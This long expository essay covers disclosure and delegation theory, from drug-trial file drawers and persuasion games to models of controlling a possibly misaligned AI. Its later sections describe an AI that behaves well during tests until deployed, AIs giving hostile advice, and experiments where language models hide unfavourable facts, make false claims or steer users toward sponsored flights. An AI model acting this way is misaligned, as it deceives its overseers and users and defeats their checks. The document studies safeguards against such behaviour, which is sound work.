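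Shareholders could try to solve the problem by paying the manager only for final results. He would then have no reason to care what investors believed in the meantime and would choose the project with the highest average outcome. But a manager needs some pay before a long project ends, and the firm may be unable to reclaim it if the project fails. Shareholders who plan to sell early also want him to announce good news while they still hold the shares. Once he has chosen the project, they would be tempted to rewrite his contract to reward a high share price, and a manager who foresees this will choose as if the contract had always included that reward.

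## Drug trials: selective evidence and rules for judging it

A seller with one piece of evidence can only show it or hide it, but a drug company that has run many trials can also mislead people by choosing which true results to show. Suppose it runs 20 independent trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The company can then show that trial and hide the others.

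A regulator that knows there were 20 trials can correct for this by requiring four successes, which a useless drug would achieve only 1.6 percent of the time. Two successes would not be enough, since 26 percent of useless drugs would get them. Alternatively, the regulator can accept a single success only if the result is so strong that luck would produce it once in 400 trials. A useless drug would then pass 4.9 percent of the time.

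A regulator that does not know the number of trials can't do either. Suppose half of all drugs work, a trial succeeds 80 percent of the time if the drug works and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't, and a company has to submit only one success. If the company ran one trial and it succeeded, the probability that the drug works is 94 percent. If it ran 20 and submitted one success, the probability is only 61 percent. A regulator that thinks both cases are equally likely will estimate the probability at 72 percent. This is unfair to a company that ran only one trial, but the company cannot prove that it ran no others.

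Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem in 1979. In his worst case, which Sparks (2009) describes in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, journals contain the 5 percent of studies that succeeded by luck, and researchers' file drawers contain the other 95 percent.

### What happened to the antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows how many trials there were, because companies seeking approval for a drug must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the FDA receives the plans before the trials start. Doctors, however, rely mostly on journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with journal articles for 12 antidepressants, using 74 trials with 12,564 patients. An update under the same title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covered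 four newer drugs, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Not positive, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| – unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| – published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| – published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
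| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The effects are differences between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations of patients' scores. For the older drugs, a doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 (94 percent) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 51 percent of the trials were positive. The older drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's data, but the journals overstated their average effect by about a third.

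Even a reader who knew about every trial could get the wrong impression, because some articles reported only certain analyses. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a reanalysis of the 2008 data, reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published in a journal, yet the drug's effect was 10 percent smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals. For nefazodone the difference was 41 percent.

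Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Companies openly reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive, or 47 percent. For the older drugs, the figure in the update is 4 of 37, or 11 percent, which differs slightly from the original count. Five of the six unpublished trials of newer drugs tested vilazodone. Two more trials, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that pooled them and changed the method of handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was significant, but it would not have been under the original method. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs.

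With only four drugs, one company's habits can change the averages a lot. The gap between journals and the FDA also disappears if the comparison includes only doses the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses that did well in trials, so that comparison leaves out many of the results companies had most reason to hide.

### Registering trials in advance

A public registry gives everyone a list of trials like the FDA's. The company records each trial and the main outcome it will measure before it knows the result, so readers can later see whether a result is missing or the company has switched to a more flattering outcome. If readers treat missing results as bad news, the unravelling argument applies again.

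The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year the registration rate rose by 73 percent in five months. A 2007 US law required registration of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest stage. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and must normally post basic results within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome.

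Many sponsors have not complied. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that 41 percent of the trials due to report results under the law had done so on time, and 64 percent had reported at all. The law provides for fines, but according to Turner and colleagues, the government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines by the time of the update. Many journals that officially require advance registration also continued to publish trials registered late or not at all.

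The list of newer antidepressant trials in the update suggests that registration still matters. Of the 30 trials, 22 have a registry number, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form, compared with two of the other eight. Among trials that were not positive, companies openly reported six of the eight registered trials but only one of the seven unregistered ones. This is weak evidence that registration caused the difference, because five of the eight unregistered trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and a company that intends to publish may be more willing to register. Turner and colleagues think that the new rules played a major role in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it anyway.

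They would prefer journals to decide before a study starts whether to publish it, judging only its question and methods. Authors then have no reason to favor one result over another to get published. By November 2021 more than 300 journals offered this format, known as Registered Reports, but few of the major medical journals did.

### When picking the best result helps

The best of several results can be more informative than one chosen at random if the evaluator knows how much selection took place. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens. In its simplest case, each trial result is the drug's true effect plus random noise. A researcher runs k trials and shows the evaluator only the highest result.

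Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and k is 20. If the noise is normally distributed, the best result is on average 1.87 above the truth, and the evaluator can subtract this. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.53, about half that of a single random trial, because the best of 20 results nearly always exceeds the truth by a similar amount. If the noise is exponential, very lucky results are more common, so the excess varies more and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.26.

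| Noise | Error, one random trial | Error, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.53 |
| Gumbel | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.26 |

The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, is the only case where selection makes no difference, because selection shifts the distribution of results upwards without changing its shape. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that with normal noise the evaluator always gains from a larger k and eventually learns the truth, but slowly. The best of 1,000 trials is about as informative as the average of eight random ones.

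The benefit depends on the evaluator knowing k. If the evaluator thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 20, it no longer knows how much to subtract, and with normal noise the error rises to 1.23. A single random trial would then be better. In an earlier draft, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) also consider selection that the evaluator is unsure about or does not expect.

The result does not cover medical journals that publish every result above some cutoff, because their readers do not see the best of a known number of results. Di Tillio and colleagues call this kind of selection truncation and show that it harms the evaluator even when the noise is normal.

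### When the company decides how much to test

A company that can secretly choose the number of trials, k, may run more than it would like. Suppose its reward equals the evaluator's estimate of the drug's effect, the evaluator has no prior view, and each trial costs 0.15. With normal noise, a second trial raises the expected best result by 0.56, a third by 0.28, a fourth by 0.18 and a fifth by 0.13. The company therefore runs four. The evaluator expects this and subtracts the average gain from selection, so the three extra trials don't raise the company's average reward. The company still runs them because the evaluator would subtract the same amount if it ran only one. The evaluator benefits because its error falls from 1 to 0.70.

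If the company can show all its results, unravelling forces it to do so. An evaluator that pays for each result it examines may then do better by announcing that it will look at only a fixed number. This saves money, and the evaluator still gets some of the benefit of the trials it doesn't see.

Secret testing is more harmful when the only decision is whether to approve the drug. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $500 million to the company, and one success is enough. Each trial of a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of success, so it is worth $25 million on average, more than it costs. The company will therefore keep testing until it succeeds, which takes 20 trials on average.

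The regulator can stop this without counting trials. If it accepts only results that luck would produce less than 2 percent of the time, another trial of a useless drug is worth less than it costs. The rule does little harm to working drugs. Their chance of success falls from 80 to about 67 percent per trial, so a company needs 1.5 trials on average instead of 1.25. But the regulator has to commit to the rule. Once companies have stopped testing useless drugs, a result that luck would produce 3 percent of the time can come only from a working one, and the regulator will want to accept it. If companies expect the regulator to give in, they will start testing useless drugs again.

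### Which two results should persuade?

A regulator may not have time to examine all the evidence a company could present. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) ask which arguments a listener should accept when the speaker can present only some of the facts.

One of their examples can be restated in terms of drug trials. Five hospitals have each tested a drug, and each trial was equally likely to succeed or fail. The regulator wants to approve the drug if at least three trials succeeded. The company knows all five results but can show only two successes. There are 32 equally likely patterns of results.

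| What persuades the regulator | Patterns wrongly approved | Patterns wrongly refused | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two successes | 10 | 0 | 31% |
| Two successes at hospitals with consecutive numbers | 4 | 1 | 16% |
| Two successes among hospitals 1–3, or at both 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |

Under the last rule, a company with three successes can always persuade the regulator, because at least two of them must be in the same group. A company with exactly two successes can do so only if both are in the same group, which is true of four of the ten possible patterns.

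No rule makes fewer than four mistakes. Ten patterns have exactly three successes. If a company with one of these patterns can get approval by showing two of its successes, a company with only those two successes will get approval too. So for each of the ten patterns, the regulator must either wrongly refuse it or wrongly approve one of the three patterns that contain just two of its successes. Each pattern with two successes is contained in only three of the ten, so three mistakes can cover at most nine of them. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that a lottery over decisions would not help.

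The regulator will want to follow this rule even if nothing binds it to do so, though the rule looks arbitrary because a success at hospital 4 is no worse than one at hospital 3. Once companies know the rule, any company with two successes in the same group will show them. A company that shows successes at 3 and 4 must therefore have exactly one in each group, and the regulator is right to refuse. When a company shows two successes from the same group, at least two in three of the possible patterns deserve approval. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener will want to follow any optimal rule without being bound to it, provided there are finitely many possible cases and the listener can only accept or refuse.

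A regulator willing to follow the best rule may still not end up with it. If companies choose their pairs without regard to the groups, a drug shown with a pair of successes deserves approval 16 times out of 26. The regulator will then approve a drug with any such pair, and no company has a reason to behave differently.

Lotteries do help when the regulator picks which claim to check, as in Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. Suppose there are three trials, approval should require two successes, and the regulator can check only one trial. The company names two trials it says succeeded, and the regulator checks one of them at random. A company with one success is approved half the time, so the chance of a mistake is 3/16. Without a lottery, the lowest possible chance of a mistake is 1/4, which the regulator can achieve, for example, by approving any company that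 can show a success in either of the first two trials.

### When a judge need not commit

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) extends this result to decisions with many possible levels, such as a salary or a prison sentence. It starts with a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejected paper, that they are worth only 30. All want the highest salary they can get.

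If the dean does not commit to a pay rule in advance, professors with good evidence show it and are paid 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, and the dean pays 50 to everyone who shows no evidence, which is the average value of that group. As in Dye's model of disclosure, professors who have no evidence are paid less than they are worth because the dean cannot tell them apart from those hiding bad evidence.

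The dean can't do better by promising a salary to anyone who reveals bad news. A professor worth 30 will reveal it only if he gets at least as much as he would by staying silent. To distinguish the two groups, the dean would have to pay professors worth 30 more than those worth 60, but he wants the information so that he can pay the professors worth 30 less. The best policy he could commit to is therefore the one he would follow anyway.

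Hart and colleagues prove that this holds under the following conditions:

- The agent wants the highest possible reward, whatever he knows.
- He can show all his evidence, and he can imitate anyone whose evidence is a subset of his own.
- Whatever the principal believes, its payoff rises up to some ideal reward and falls beyond it.
- The agent tells the whole truth when he loses nothing by it, and there is a tiny chance that he does so anyway.

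The last condition rules out bad equilibria like those the drug regulator could get stuck in. Without it, everyone might stay silent because the dean would take even good news as a sign of hidden bad news.

Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to silence. US courts commit not to treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt. In the model, this commitment cannot help them distinguish the guilty from the innocent, so Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to take silence as evidence of guilt. English law has allowed this to some extent since 1994. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a court's only aim is to fit the punishment to the crime, which leaves out other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure.

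Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, prove a similar result for several agents, such as departments competing for one new post. A dean could get a department to admit that its candidate is weak by promising it a better chance of the post, but he wants to know about weak candidates in order to give them a worse chance. The result requires that the agents' private information be independent and that each agent be able to present all its evidence. An agent's preferences may depend on what it knows, but all its types must rank the outcomes on the same scale, though some may prefer the top and others the bottom. For instance, some employees may want a task that others want to avoid.

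A time limit can violate the condition that the agent can present all the evidence. The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) give the example of a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, so she cannot prove that she can play both. The drug company with three successes and room to report only two also cannot present all its evidence, but the regulator did not need commitment in that case because it had only two possible decisions.

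Commitment becomes valuable again if agents want different things. In another example from Hart and colleagues, half of professors are worth 60 and want as much money as possible. The other half have evidence that they are worth 30 and want a salary close to 50, because higher pay would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, they all stay silent and get 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence, the weaker professors reveal their evidence, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean now pays half of the professors what they are worth and is still off by 15 for the rest. But once he knows a silent professor is worth 60, he will want to pay 60 instead of 75, and at 60 the weaker professors would stay silent too.

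### Hidden evidence and hidden options

Commitment can matter even when all agents want the same thing. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example with three possible decisions, which could describe a drug that treats one of two diseases. Suppose 40 percent of drugs treat disease A and 60 percent treat disease B. If a drug treats B, the company has a trial that proves it. If it treats A, the company has no evidence to present. Whichever disease the drug treats, the company most prefers approval for A, the larger market, then approval for B, then refusal. The regulator gains 1 by approving a drug for the right disease, loses 1 by approving it for the wrong one, and gets 0 by refusing.

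The regulator's best rule is to approve the drug for B if it sees the trial and to refuse it otherwise. Every company with a trial then shows it, and the regulator gets 0.6 on average. But then a drug without a trial must treat A, and the regulator will want to approve it for A. Companies that expect this will hide their trials. If the regulator can't commit to its rule, it gets only 0.2.

The conditions of Hart and colleagues fail here because the regulator's payoff does not have a single peak. For a drug that treats A, the payoff falls from 0 to −1 and then rises to 1 as the decision moves up the company's ranking from refusal to B to A. When the regulator is unsure, it has no middle option like the dean's salary of 50.

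A more basic difference between delegated project choice and these evidence games is that a hidden project does not change the value of the proposed one. In the merger example, an authority that suspects the firms of hiding merger B will still accept merger A, because A is better than nothing whether or not B exists.

In the model of Hart and colleagues, the agent's message changes the principal's beliefs but not its options. A dean who suspects that a silent professor is hiding a rejected paper can pay him less, and will want to do so even without having committed to it. In project choice, the agent's message also determines which options the principal can choose, so suspicion alone gives the authority no reason to refuse A unless the firms could still propose B later. In that case, the authority may gain by refusing A and waiting, which is why delay could replace commitment in one of the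 merger review models.

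## A medical AI that may be misaligned: limits on inputs and treatment rates

A threshold protects a principal even from a hostile agent, as long as the principal can check each proposal. A hospital that lets an AI system choose which patients to treat can't check the AI's choices, because nobody knows whether a treatment will help a particular patient until they try it. The hospital may also not know whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with the hospital's. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) works out what the hospital can do in advance to limit the harm a misaligned AI can do.

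In the model, treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving the patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital sorts patients into groups, for example by age, and knows what share of each group the treatment would help. The AI also sees other inputs, such as scans or genetic markers, and unlike the hospital, it knows how they relate to the treatment's success.

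The hospital can fix the share of each group that the AI must treat, and it can limit how much the AI's inputs reveal. An input limit is a pair of bounds on the chance of success. With bounds of 20 and 80 percent, no input value can pick out patients whose chance of success is below 20 percent or above 80 percent.

The best-case payoff assumes that the AI is aligned and that the inputs are as useful to it as the bounds allow. The worst-case payoff assumes that the AI's goal is to do as much harm as possible and that the inputs are as useful as possible for that goal. The hospital maximises η times the worst-case payoff plus (1 − η) times the best-case payoff, where η is the weight it puts on the worst case. The frontier is the set of payoff pairs in which neither payoff can rise unless the other falls.

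### A group with a 30 percent success rate

Suppose the treatment would help 30 percent of a group. Treating nobody yields 0, and treating everybody yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the hospital leaves the inputs unrestricted but requires the AI to treat exactly 30 percent of the group, an aligned AI may find exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 0.3. A misaligned AI may instead treat only patients who do not benefit, for a payoff of −0.3. Without the fixed share, the misaligned AI could treat all 70 percent who do not benefit.

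Reducing the share to 10 percent changes the payoffs to 0.1 and −0.1, which shrinks the hospital's possible gain and possible loss in the same proportion. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted inputs the frontier is always a straight line with a slope of −1. In that case, a hospital that puts more than half the weight on the worst case should ignore the AI altogether.

Limits on the inputs can improve these terms, but only if the hospital chooses the right side to limit.

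| Chances of success the inputs may reveal | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Gain per unit of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 30% | 0.30 | −0.30 | 1.0 |
| 20% to 80% | 17% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0 to 80% | 38% | 0.23 | −0.38 | 0.6 |
| 20% to 100% | 12.5% | 0.125 | −0.075 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the inputs might single out 12.5 percent of the group who are certain to benefit. The other 87.5 percent would each have a 20 percent chance, which keeps the group's average at 30 percent. An aligned AI treats the first set of patients and earns 0.125. A misaligned AI fills its quota from the second set, but it can do less harm because a fifth of those patients benefit. The hospital has let the AI see which patients are certain to benefit but hidden which ones are hopeless cases. An aligned AI has little use for the hidden information, since the hospital would leave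 most of these patients untreated anyway.

To find the best lower bound τ, set the upper bound to 1 and let p be the group's success rate. The largest share of patients who can be certain to benefit is (p − τ)/(1 − τ), and the AI treats that share. Each treated patient is worth 1 in the best case and 2τ − 1 in the worst, so the hospital maximises

[(p − τ)/(1 − τ)] × [1 − 2η(1 − τ)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)), as long as this lies between 0 and p.

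| Weight on the worst case, η | Best lower bound | Share treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or less | 0 | 30% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.40 | 6% | 25% | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| 0.50 | 16% | 16% | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 | 24% | 8% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.71 or more | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the treatment helps most of a group, the hospital's default is to treat everyone, and the AI finds patients to leave out. The hospital should then let the AI's inputs reveal clear harm without restriction, but limit how well they can identify patients who are sure to benefit.

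### Why reliance starts near 50 percent

A lower bound on the chance of success cannot exceed the group's average. In a group with a 10 percent success rate, a misaligned AI still treats patients of whom 90 percent do not benefit, even under the tightest bound, at a loss of 0.8 per patient. If the success rate is 44 percent, the loss can be as low as 0.11. A correctly treated patient is worth 1 in either group, so the hospital risks a much smaller loss for the same gain in the second group.

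In general, the smallest possible loss per patient is 1 − 2p when p is below one half. Using the AI is worthwhile if (1 − η) × 1 exceeds η(1 − 2p), that is, if η is below 1/(2(1 − p)). For groups with p above one half, replace p with 1 − p. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups. For each group, the table shows the weight η at which the hospital stops using the AI and the hospital's best policy when η is 5/8.

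| Age | Success rate | Stops using the AI at η = | Chances the inputs may reveal | Share treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 | 33% to 100% | 17% | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 | 0 to 75% | 94% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 | nothing new | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle group, treating everyone would yield 0.40, so the AI can add 0.06 or cost 0.03.

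The 50 percent mark comes from the assumption that a useless treatment does as much harm as a successful one does good. If a useless treatment did three times as much harm, the hospital would want to treat only patients with at least a 75 percent chance of success. Fudenberg and Liang show that reliance then starts near 75 percent, using a slightly different measure of distance. They do not work out the best bounds for groups between 50 and 75 percent.

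### What changed after the first version

In the September 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang (2025), the AI reported how its inputs related to success, and the hospital treated everyone whose reported chance of success was at least one half. The hospital did not fix the share of people treated, and it could check only that the report matched the group's known success rate.

This let a misaligned AI do more harm. Suppose the treatment helps 40 percent of patients, and an input divides them into two sets, one with 40 percent of the patients and the other with 60 percent. The AI could report that two thirds of the larger set would benefit and none of the smaller. That report matches the known average, so the hospital would treat the larger set, even if nobody in it would actually benefit. In that case the payoff would be −0.6. If the hospital always treated a fixed 40 percent of patients,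 the payoff could not fall below −0.4.

The advice in 2025 was therefore to give the AI inputs that single out rare kinds of patient. In a group with a 30 percent success rate, an input that separates 10 percent from the rest lets the AI get at most that 10 percent treated. It can't claim that half of the other 90 percent would benefit, because that would exceed the known average. In the 2026 version, the fixed share limits treatment directly, and choosing how common each input value is brings no further gain. Limits on what the inputs reveal are now half of the main result, whereas in 2025 they were an extension, solved only for success rates up to one third.

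### Advice that is truthful with a known probability

Doctors often keep the final decision and use the AI only for advice. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, assume that the AI reports its information truthfully with a known probability and otherwise says whatever would do the most harm. The doctor wants the highest payoff she can guarantee.

A doctor who can only treat or not treat, and has no information of her own, should follow the AI either always or never. In the group where 30 percent of patients would benefit, following an AI that knows exactly which ones yields 0.3 if it is truthful and −0.7 if it is hostile, so she should follow it only if the probability that it is truthful is above 70 percent. A hospital that fixes the share treated at 30 percent loses at most 0.3, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent. If it also sets the best input limits, the threshold falls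 to 29 percent, provided the inputs are as informative as the limits allow. A doctor with one patient cannot enforce a quota, so an institution that makes many decisions can use a less trustworthy AI than she can.

When the doctor can vary her response, she should believe moderate reports and discount extreme ones. Suppose an AI reports the probability that a scan shows a tumour. Half of all scans show one, and all probabilities are equally common. The doctor's loss is the squared distance between her response and the truth.

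| Probability that the AI is truthful | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is truthful 90 percent of the time, the doctor should respond to a report of 98 percent as if it were 76 percent. A hostile AI does the most damage with extreme reports, so moderate ones come only from a truthful AI. The doctor doesn't need to commit to this rule, because if she expects a hostile AI to do as much damage as it can, 76 percent is the correct inference from any higher report.

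The AI can be useful at lower levels of trust when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases and a truthful AI always names the right one. To make its reports worthless, a hostile AI would have to arrange that each disease is named a third of the time, whatever the patient has. This is impossible if the AI is truthful more than a third of the time.

In practice the probability of honesty is uncertain, and users may try to learn it from experience. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a user who repeatedly delegates to an AI of unknown honesty and ability. The AI reports how confident it is in each task. In the last period, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. The user may still delegate when the AI reports high confidence, if the AI's reputation for ability is good enough to offset the risk of a bluff.

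### When misalignment is only partial

Few agents are perfectly loyal or completely hostile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) weighs an agent's misalignment against its accuracy and its reach (the options open to it).

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. On her own she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two wrong values. If he shared her goals, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values every result at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he sometimes opens the box when it would be better for her to leave it shut, or the reverse. Letting him decide gives her an average of 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should decide for herself.

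In another example the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob can again rule out one wrong value, but he cares about the square root of each gain or loss. If Bob decides for free, Alice makes about $23 on average, compared with $29 if he shared her goals. His information is worth more to her here than his different tastes cost. (In the paper she also pays him $50, which is more than his help is worth.)

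These calculations depend on knowing what sort of decision the agent will face. Herrmann and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that a principal should be willing to hand over whatever decision comes up only if the agent is near-perfectly aligned with her. Bob would have to prefer every option that Alice would prefer once she knew what he believed and wanted. If they disagreed about even one pair of options, she could face a choice between just those two, and she would regret letting him make it.

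If Bob's worst option is better for Alice than her own best option, she gains by delegating to him even if he is hostile to her. But an agent with greater reach may also have worse options available, and then she has more to lose.

### Tests that look like real use

A hospital could also test whether the AI is misaligned before using it. But an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the hospital deploys it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal that can make tests look exactly like real use and erase the AI's memory after each one.

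In their model, a misaligned AI gains R if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the principal does not deploy it. Because it can't tell where it is, it must behave well with the same probability γ every time. Suppose the principal deploys only an AI that behaves well in all N tests. The misaligned AI's average payoff is then

γᴺ[R − (R + 1)γ],

which is highest at γ = NR/[(N + 1)(R + 1)]. If R is 1, it passes a single test 25 percent of the time, five tests 1.3 percent of the time and ten tests 0.04 percent of the time. An aligned AI always passes.

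When R is larger, the principal may do better by deploying a misaligned AI and relying on the AI's uncertainty to restrain it. With R = 3, the AI prefers to be deployed as long as it behaves well less than 75 percent of the time. If good and bad behaviour matter equally to the principal, an AI that behaves well 75 percent of the time is worth 0.5 to the principal. But the principal can get this result only by committing to a deployment rule, while it can screen out misaligned AIs without any commitment.

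The memory loss matters most for a principal that can't commit. A principal that can commit could instead choose the number of tests at random and let the AI remember everything. It would then sometimes have to deploy an AI it knew nothing about, even though it would not want to at that point.

Chen and colleagues also consider an AI that receives imperfect clues about whether it is being tested. With commitment and enough tests, the principal can still screen almost perfectly, but the tests would be useless if the clues were conclusive.

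### Control over what the agent knows

In most of the earlier cases, the principal might choose a less expert adviser, but it cannot remove one fact from an adviser's mind. A principal using an AI system can choose which parts of a patient's record to supply, and can run the same system again with no memory of the last case. People sometimes restrict human agents similarly, for instance by having examiners mark anonymous scripts, but they can rarely do it so precisely.

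All three approaches to a possibly hostile AI depend on withholding information from it. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital withholds inputs, and Chen and colleagues' principal withholds the fact that a test is under way. Dworczak and Smolin note that their doctor should never share her own information with the AI. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) shows that loyalty also matters when an AI acts as a person's proxy. Telling the proxy the truth is optimal exactly when the proxy serves the user, and not the platform, across everything it can do.

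An input limit has a great advantage over inspecting the AI's reasoning because it applies to the data. If nothing in the inputs can identify patients with less than a 20 percent chance of success, a more capable model can't identify them either. This holds only if the hospital knows all the information the AI can access. A general-purpose model that reads free-text notes may infer from them what the hospital removed from other fields, and one that can search the web or other records may find information about the patient that isn't in its inputs.

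The hospital must also know that the bounds are correct. Fudenberg and Liang assume that it can find or construct inputs with any bounds it likes, and they leave open how to derive bounds from real data. With a few broad categories, the hospital could estimate the success rate in each from past patients. But twenty yes-or-no items produce more than a million combinations, far too many to estimate one by one. If the hospital had reliable success rates for every combination, it could choose the patients itself.

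Adding noise would guarantee a bound without any outcome data. Suppose the hospital replaces two thirds of the records in the 30 percent group with those of other patients in the group, chosen at random. The chance of success given what the AI sees is then between 20 and 53 percent, however informative the original records were. The noise lowers the maximum as well as raising the minimum because it hides patients for whom treatment is certain to succeed along with those for whom it is hopeless. If 30 percent of the group were treated, the hospital would gain at most 0.02 and could lose 0.18. The one-sided limit that the theory recommends requires some knowledge of outcomes.

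Limits on treatment rates are much easier to verify than limits on inputs. US regulators already use selection rates by group to decide which employers to investigate, and approval and denial rates to decide which lenders to investigate. A hospital could count how many patients the AI treats in each age group without understanding how it chose them. But a limit on the treatment rate cannot by itself improve the trade-off between possible gain and possible loss.

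## Language-model agents: tests of what they choose, show and withhold

The theory in the earlier sections assumes that the agent has a goal, but a language model may produce a skewed shortlist without having one. Suppose a user asks an AI travel assistant for flights to Mumbai, and the assistant leaves out the cheapest one. It may be pursuing a goal that a more expensive flight serves. Its operator, the company that runs it, may have told it to favour certain airlines. Or it may just tend to pick whatever comes first in a list.

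The user sees the same shortlist whatever produced it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Thresholds and rivals improve an agent's proposals because the agent is trying to get them accepted, and a habit of picking the first item doesn't come from that aim. Most experiments so far gave the model an instruction, so they show more about how models pursue a goal they are given than about any goals of their own.

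### Hiding facts that the other side could check

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play a disclosure game against one another. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and its payoff falls slightly with each one it states. Half of the facts can be checked, but the receiver gets only a few checks before it must estimate all of them. The sender gains from high estimates of some facts and from accurate estimates of the rest. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses everything it gained by persuasion. Every pairing played 90 games.

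| Sender | Left out, 12 facts | Left out, 24 facts | False claims about checkable facts, 12 facts (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 54% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 60% | 0.00 |

The percentages weight each fact by its importance to the sender. To see how checking affects the sender, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate with none.

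So reliable checking led the sender to withhold information instead of lying, as most of the delegation models assume an agent will. But this comparison used a single pair of models, and the version without checks also removed the cost of making claims. The table's figures average over games with tight and generous checking budgets, so they don't show how omission changes as checks become scarcer.

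A receiver who reasons as Grossman and Milgrom describe assumes the worst about anything the sender leaves out. In the 24-fact game, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini instead guessed close to the average they would have expected before reading the message. Jin and colleagues found a similar lack of scepticism in people. It is more defensible in the 24-fact game, because stating a fact carried a penalty for the sender, and the sender had no reason to mislead about some facts.

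A model may also omit facts because it is copying the prompt's sample answer. GPT-4.1 mini never made a false claim, but it left out half of what mattered in the smaller game. The sample answer stated only four facts, so a model that copied it would have left out most of the 12. The prompt also told every sender to maximise its own payoff, so even clearly strategic omissions don't show that a model would hide things unprompted.

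### When a sponsor pays the operator

Operators now have a commercial reason to give such instructions. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and these reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's prompt suggested, but did not order, that the assistant prioritize certain airlines. The assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro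 and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

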